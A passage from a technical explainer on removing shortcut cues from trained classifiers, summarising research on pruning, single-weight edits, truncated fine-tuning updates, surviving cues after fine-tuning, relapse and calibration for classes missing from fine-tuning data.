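where E is the average over the clean set and λ sets the strength of the pruning. With λ = 0.1, a neuron whose squared activation averages 1 keeps 91% of its output, and one that averages 0.001 keeps about 1%. Pruning therefore weakens the network's response to features absent from the clean set, which fine-tuning on the same images would mostly leave alone.

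This works poorly when neurons mix the cue with the core feature. Suppose one neuron computes x + a and another x − a, where x is the bird's shape and a the background. On plain grey, a is zero and both neurons equal x, so the method keeps both. A second version therefore prunes principal components, which are combinations of neurons that vary independently on the clean set. In this example, the components are the sum and the difference of the two neurons. The difference, 2a, is always zero on grey, so pruning removes it, and both neurons then compute roughly x. This version still cannot separate shape from background in a lone neuron that computes x + 4a.

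Linhardt and colleagues used 700 clean images per class and tested the networks with the cue added to every test image. On skin lesions, where the cue was a coloured patch, pruning components was the only method that raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Full fine-tuning on the clean images left accuracy almost unchanged, as in the earlier experiments with cue-free data. When the cue was a watermark on photographs of cartons, pruning did best on two of three tasks and fine-tuning did best on the third. No method helped when the cue was a grey frame around mountain bikes.

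The clearest result comes from a text experiment, in which the researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews after adding "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive ones. When every test review ended with this sentence, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Pruning with 2,000 clean reviews raised it to 88.8%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.4% to 90.1%. The cue may have been unusually easy to learn, because DistilBERT splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine". The model didn't learn a shortcut when the researchers left out "unrefined".

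Pruning also removes useful features that happen to be unnecessary for classifying the clean set. With 25 images per class, accuracy on clean images tended to fall. In CelebA, the pruned network found more of the blond men but fewer of the blond people in hats or blurred photographs, where the hair is hard to see. Without examples of the cue, the developer can't weigh the benefit of pruning against the lost accuracy. Linhardt and colleagues suggest choosing the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean images by no more than 1% to 5%.

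### Editing a single weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change only one last-layer weight per class. To find it, they copy the network and train a new last layer on the copy to recognise the cue, for example to tell water from land. They then score each connection by its activations and gradients for the cue, favouring connections that few other classes share. Finally, they edit the weight in the original network that corresponds to the highest-scoring connection.

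If **w** is the list of weights for a label and wⱼ is the chosen one, its replacement is

wⱼ′ = −(‖**w**‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ.

This makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one, which Hakemi and colleagues present as cancelling the weight's contribution. But with weights (2, 1), editing the first gives −(5 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1, so the feature still affects the score, now in the opposite direction. In practice they apply only part of the change:

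r · wⱼ′ + (1 − r) · wⱼ.

In the example, r = 2/3 would set the weight to zero. The best values were about 13% on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent, with Hakemi and colleagues' figures for Deep Feature Reweighting, the last-layer method described earlier, for comparison:

| | Before | One weight edited | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
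| CelebA | 48.8 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| MetaShift | 62.1 | 78.3 | 72.8 |

Although the change is tiny, finding the weight took 749 images labelled by cue for MetaShift, 16,788 for Waterbirds and 202,599 for CelebA. The CelebA figure is the size of the whole dataset, so it must include the test photographs. Hakemi and colleagues describe the method as needing no group labels, but they choose r by watching which group does worst, which requires images labelled by both class and cue.

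A single weight also can't separate features that two concepts share. The researchers tried to remove each digit in turn from a network that sorted digits into odd and even. The edit worked for every digit except 3, probably because almost everything that identifies a 3 also appears in an 8.

### Truncating a fine-tuning update

When a network has learned its shortcut during fine-tuning, a developer who still has the earlier weights can edit the difference between the two versions. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, decompose this difference for each weight matrix:

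W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one change like the one in the wheel example, and the singular value σᵢ gives its size. The method keeps only the largest terms and adds their sum to the base weights.

They tried this on three language models and four text classification datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. In all 12 combinations, truncation narrowed the accuracy gap between common and rare groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Keeping 5% to 20% of the terms worked best. Keeping the smallest terms or a random selection worked less well. The procedure uses no group labels, but finding the best cut-off does, because it requires measuring the gap.

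Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning puts the main task into the large terms and the shortcut into the small ones. But truncation also moves the network back towards its base version, which may explain part of the gain. In one test, they put a marker in front of every negative film review, so fine-tuning taught the model little except the marker. Accuracy on balanced data was 51%. Keeping only 5% of the terms raised it to 87%, close to the base model's 88%, so truncation had mostly undone the fine-tuning.

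The method therefore does not apply to a shortcut that the base weights already contain. If a developer fine-tunes the network to correct that shortcut, the difference between the old and new weights contains the correction, and truncating that difference could discard part of the correction. For Waterbirds, the base would be the ImageNet network, before it learned to link birds to backgrounds, but Sun and Troitskii tested only language models.

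### What an edit requires

Fine-tuning can correct a shortcut that nobody has identified if the new data break the correlation. X-rays from hospitals with a different mix of patients might break it even if the developer has never noticed the metal token. To rewrite a rule, the developer must identify the cue and alter it in a picture without changing anything else. The automated repainting from the larger test can help find the cue. When Santurkar and colleagues repainted grass, accuracy fell by 25% on croquet balls but did not change on collies.

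Pruning does not require anyone to name the cue, but like the other edits, it depends on the network representing the cue separately enough to change it alone. Someone must also decide whether the edit suits every class. Making snow equivalent to road, for example, would be a mistake for any class that the network can recognise only by its snow. During fine-tuning, labelled examples of that class would reveal the conflict by raising the loss, but the rewriting method uses no labels that could reveal it.

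## What survives of the old rule, and what fine-tuning damages

A classifier may pass the usual tests after fine-tuning and still contain its old rule. Fine-tuning can remove the cue's influence, or it can leave it in place and strengthen the core feature until it outweighs the cue. After 1,000 steps, the two-weight classifier from earlier had core and shortcut weights of (6.97, 0.07) when trained on balanced pictures and (6.91, 4) when trained on cue-free ones. Both versions correctly label a waterbird on land if the bird is in plain view. But if trees hide half the bird, x is 0.5, and the first version gives a score of 3.4 while the second gives −0.5 and labels the bird a landbird.

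### Wrappers over old capabilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked for this difference inside small transformers whose tasks they had designed. They compiled a known program into the weights of some networks and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they pretrained a network mostly to count the a's in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the b's.

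In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. This works for "tabtb", with one a and two b's, but gives 2 instead of 3 for "tabbb". Networks that had rarely counted b's in pretraining tended to learn this trick, and did well only on strings with exactly one more b than a.

Fine-tuning made only a small change inside these networks. When it used a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, while accuracy on b's fell. A linear classifier could also still predict the number of a's from the network's intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper, because it changes the output of the old procedure but leaves the procedure intact.

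They then trained the networks to count a's again. Networks that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison network that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the larger of two learning rates. The networks that had often counted b's were therefore much faster than the comparison network, but those that had rarely done so, which have the clearest wrapper, were only modestly faster.

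A similar test used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for models fine-tuned with one of three methods, at the larger learning rate, and for a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining.

| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
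|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The two models started out equally unlikely to write a twist, but the first relearned to write them much faster. Nearly all the percentages reported for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, which makes the individual percentages imprecise.

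These results apply only partly to correcting a shortcut. In the grammar experiment, every string began with markers for the task and the letter to count. The number of a's was never the target during fine-tuning, so nothing in the data directly penalised the old procedure. Cue-free images don't directly penalise the old rule either, but counterexamples do. The learning rate also mattered, as it did in Lubana and colleagues' image experiments. In the compiled networks, the larger rate changed which letters the network attended to, but only when the fine-tuning data lacked the correlation that made the trick work.

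Last-layer retraining produces something like a wrapper by design, since restoring the old last layer brings back the old rule in full.

### A text classifier that still reads the cue

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) provides evidence from a model closer to an ordinary classifier. Laya is a text encoder with 421 million weights that picks one option from a list without generating text. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. The description is supposed to define the option, but Laya often relies on the name instead.

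To measure this shortcut, Khan and colleagues moved each name onto another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. They compared the released model with two fine-tuned versions of it, one trained on 2,818 examples with ordinary names and the other on the same examples plus 761 copies with changed names. They also blocked the connections through which the model reads either the names or the descriptions in four middle layers. The table shows the percentage of 320 questions on which each version followed the name.

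| Version | Nothing blocked | Names blocked | Descriptions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54.1 | 28.1 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary names | 66.9 | 16.2 | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned with changed names added | 11.2 | 4.7 | 55.9 |

Fine-tuning with changed names reduced the shortcut to 11.2%, but blocking the descriptions raised it back to 55.9%, about the level of the released model. In a second model trained the same way, it rose from 15.9% to 58.1%. Khan and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still uses the names, but that the descriptions outweigh them.

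This evidence is usable for classifiers because the model chooses among fixed options and the correction leaves those options unchanged. The result is less surprising than it looks because most of the fine-tuning examples still had their ordinary names, which remained a good guide to the answer, so training put little pressure on the model to stop using them. A model given no description might also reasonably use the name. The test questions are synthetic, and blocking connections creates internal states that never occurred in training.

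The study also repeats the earlier comparison of counterexamples and cue-free examples, this time on text. Some of the changed names were neutral strings such as letters or numbers, which remove the cue. Others were real names moved onto the wrong descriptions, which makes them counterexamples. A model fine-tuned with only neutral names added still followed the name on 51.6% of all 951 questions, compared with 6.8% for a model fine-tuned with only moved names added.

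The correction transferred only partly to unfamiliar sets of options. Khan and colleagues trained another pair of models without two of the four sets. The model trained with changed names followed the name 9.2% of the time on the sets it had seen and 27.3% on the two new ones. The model trained on ordinary names did so 53.7% of the time on the sets it had seen and 68.2% on the new ones.

### Cues in the features of debiased models

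Other researchers have looked for surviving cues by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the cue from a network's features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the more strongly training pushed a text model away from a bias, the easier the bias was to extract from its features. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports similar results on three datasets, including MultiNLI. Every debiasing method tested there except the paper's own made at least some cues easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

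One possible reason is that a network may need to represent a cue to discount it, as when the last layer cancelled the background in x + 4a. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the cue affects the predictions. In Khan and colleagues' models, a probe identified an option's name almost equally well whether or not fine-tuning had included changed names, although the models behaved very differently.

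### Better scores with the same shortcut

When success is judged by a higher score on a new dataset, as it usually is, the shortcut must fail on that dataset. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) found that shortcuts often still work on new datasets for models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. One shortcut in this task is to choose words that appear close to words from the question.

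To measure how much a model relies on the answer being near a question word, researchers split the test questions into those with the correct answer near a question word and those with it further away. They repeatedly drew 800 questions from each group and recorded the range of accuracies. Their measure, prediction bias, is the lower end of the better group's range minus the upper end of the worse group's range, or zero if the ranges overlap. A prediction bias of 5 means that the model's accuracy on the two groups very probably differs by at least 5 points.

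Mikula and colleagues applied three debiasing methods to BERT models trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. One method makes the model less confident on examples that the shortcut helps to solve. When used against the nearby-words shortcut, it raised the average score on three other datasets by 2.8 points, but it also raised prediction bias, which measures reliance on the shortcut, by 1.1 points. Another method reduced prediction bias the most on average but lowered scores on the other datasets by 5.3 points. Models that relied less on the shortcut therefore did not reliably score higher on other datasets.

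A rise of 1.1 points is small, and the stronger evidence comes from models trained directly on the other datasets. Every shortcut that a model learned from SQuAD also appeared in a model trained on at least one other dataset, and a model trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, relied more heavily on all of them. So a model can improve on new data by using the same shortcut better. The exception was AdversarialQA, whose writers tried to make an existing model fail. Training on it reduced reliance on every shortcut whose effect exceeded the natural difference in difficulty between the two groups, which the researchers estimated from human answers.

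Weakening one shortcut can strengthen another. Where each of the three methods worked best, prediction bias for the other shortcuts rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

### Relapse under later training

Developers often keep training a classifier after a correction, and the later data may contain the old correlation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested how quickly such data can undo a good rule. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 picture. At first, the texture matched the picture's class 10% of the time, which is no better than chance. They then continued training on data in which the texture strongly predicted the class.

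Before this second stage, the networks correctly classified 30.5% of pictures with a conflicting texture and chose the class the texture indicated for 6.8%. After one pass through the shortcut-rich data, they classified 4.7% of these pictures correctly and chose the texture's class for 82.7%. After 48 passes, they chose the texture's class every time.

This is a relapse only in a loose sense, because the networks had not relied on the texture before. They had also learned the objects poorly, with an accuracy of 30.5%, so they still had plenty of error to reduce in the second stage by using the texture. A classifier with a strong core rule might take longer to adopt a shortcut. After the two-weight classifier has trained for 1,000 steps on balanced pictures, one more step on a waterbird on water adds only about 0.0009 to each weight. But if an old shortcut survives in the features, as in the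 counting experiments, it may return faster than a new one would form.

Keeping some counterexamples in every later update may prevent much of the loss, as experiments with frozen features suggest. Park and colleagues fitted new last layers to seven kinds of image features, including raw pixels, and varied how often the texture matched the class in the training pictures. Accuracy on pictures whose texture conflicted with their class was 56.9% when the two matched only by chance in training, 44.9% when they matched in 75% of the training pictures, and 11.4% when they always matched.

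However, a rise in cue use after further training isn't always a relapse. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) took language models that had learned to follow misleading cues less often and fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. Cue following rose whichever method had been used to correct the model, but it also rose in the uncorrected model. For the Gemma models, subtracting that general rise left no clear relapse. A developer who tests for relapse should therefore give the uncorrected classifier the same further training.

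### An age shortcut in eye images

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) found that a small, biased dataset can strengthen a shortcut without changing overall performance. The study used RETFound, a network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age. The smaller dataset, PAPILA, has 420 eyes from 210 patients, and its healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients. A classifier can therefore do well by treating older-looking eyes as diseased.

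Sharma compared a classifier fitted to frozen RETFound features with versions in which the last 4 of the network's 24 blocks were also trained on the eye images. The shortcut is measured by the correlation between the glaucoma score and age among eyes without glaucoma, and by the drop in AUC when each diseased eye is compared only with healthy eyes of similar age. Ranges cover three training runs.

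| | AUC | Correlation with age | Drop after age matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, frozen | 0.826 | 0.259 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827–0.837 | 0.465–0.499 | 0.097–0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, frozen | 0.827 | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910–0.912 | 0.145–0.152 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning nearly doubled the correlation with age while the AUC hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem. On ODIR-5K, which has 6,713 eyes and only a weak link between age and glaucoma, the AUC rose by more than 0.08 and the gain held on age-matched eyes. The datasets differ in both size and bias, so the comparison can't show which caused the problem on PAPILA.

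Sharma also tried to erase age and sex from the frozen features by removing the directions that represented them. Linear probes could then no longer predict age, but a small neural network still could. On ODIR-5K, the network's AUC for distinguishing patients over 60 from younger ones was 0.722 before erasure and 0.715 or 0.721 afterwards, depending on the erasure method. A linear probe's failure to detect a cue is therefore weak evidence that the cue is gone.

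### Labels missing from the fine-tuning data

Giving up a cue that usually works reduces mean accuracy, as last-layer retraining showed. Fine-tuning can also do damage unrelated to the cue. A common case is a small dataset that covers only some of the classifier's labels, such as when a developer has counterexamples for automobiles and trucks but no other classes.

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on drawings or sketches from half the classes, then tested it on drawings or sketches from all of them. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes in the fine-tuning data but fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the absent classes.

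The network had not forgotten the absent classes. To test the features alone, Mai and colleagues averaged the features of held-out images from each class and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. Accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% afterwards, probably because a training step changes the features of similar images in similar ways. What the network learns from a sketch of a dog therefore also helps it classify a sketch of a wolf.

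The damage is in the scores. The probability that a classifier gives to an absent label c is the product of two parts:

p(c) = p(any absent label) × p(c, given that the label is absent).

The first part collapsed, but the second remained accurate, so the network could still tell the absent classes apart. With the cross-entropy loss, each training example raises the score of its own label and lowers all the others. Absent labels have no examples to raise their scores, so those scores only fall. They fall in much the same way, which preserves their order.

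Mai and colleagues correct the fine-tuned network by adding one constant, γ, to the scores of all labels absent from the fine-tuning data. Suppose only "dog" was in that data, and the network scores a sketch of a truck as 6 for "dog", 4 for "truck" and 2 for "bus". It predicts "dog", though it correctly ranks "truck" above "bus". Setting γ to 3 raises "truck" to 7 and "bus" to 5, so the prediction becomes "truck".

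Two proposed methods choose γ without images of the absent classes. The first measures how far the absent labels' scores lie below those of the other wrong labels on the fine-tuning images. The second treats some of the fine-tuning classes as absent and finds the value of γ that balances accuracy between those classes and the other fine-tuning classes. The table gives average accuracies in per cent for drawings and sketches.

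| | Fine-tuned classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 |
| γ from the score gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 |
| γ from simulated absence | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| γ chosen on the test images | 73.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

Calibration thus recovers more than the lost accuracy, though having images of every class would still be much better. On a second group of eight datasets, however, simulated absence produced a γ so high that accuracy over all classes fell from 62.8% to 57.4%.

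Fine-tuning doesn't always improve the features. With only five fine-tuning classes from Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, the features became somewhat worse for the absent classes. The main result held at every learning rate tested with plain gradient descent, but only at small ones with the Adam optimiser. Freezing the last layer gave worse features than full fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues suggest this is because the network must then lower the absent labels' scores by changing the features.

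The new data in these experiments differed from the old in style, and there was no particular shortcut to correct. Adding γ makes the model predict absent classes more often, but it can't change which attributes their scores depend on. After calibration, a developer would still need to test the absent classes on images with the shortcut cue kept, removed and randomised.

### Losses on other distributions

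Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on images unlike the new data, much like the third outcome of the inoculation test, in which ordinary accuracy falls. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues measured this in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024) with eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, blurred or noisy photographs, and objects from unusual viewpoints. They fine-tuned a classifier on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant.

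The results depended heavily on the pretraining data. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet alone started with an average accuracy of about 42% and gained 1.3 points. Two transformers of the same design had trained on much larger collections, of 400 million and two billion images, before training on ImageNet. They started at about 60% and lost 38 points, ending far below the ImageNet-only model.

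Hwang and colleagues attribute much of this loss to small fine-tuning sets. They took a model pretrained on two billion images and fine-tuned it on a few ordinary ImageNet photographs per class, and its accuracy fell on both ImageNet and its variants. Larger samples did less damage, but changing the learning rate or the length of training did not remove the effect. They did not find out why models with more pretraining data lose more accuracy.

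Some of the losses in the benchmark may also come from classes missing from the fine-tuning data. One variant covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and fine-tuning the ImageNet model on it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 79.2% to 69.8%. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether calibration would recover part of this loss.

Training only the last layer limited the average loss to 2 points for both models with large pretraining sets. Another remedy is to average the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. The best version, which also included two networks fine-tuned with penalties against forgetting, raised the ImageNet model's gain from 1.3 points to 3.9. For the model pretrained on two billion images, it reduced the loss from 38 points to 18.

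Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights can weaken or undo the correction of a shortcut, because the pretrained weights contain the old rule. In the two-weight classifier, ten steps on balanced pictures change the core and shortcut weights from (1, 4) to (3.45, 1.62), which is enough to label a waterbird on land correctly. Averaging these two pairs gives about (2.2, 2.8), and the classifier gets the picture wrong again. If fine-tuning runs for 1,000 steps, the average is about (4.0, 2.0), and the correction is weaker but still present.
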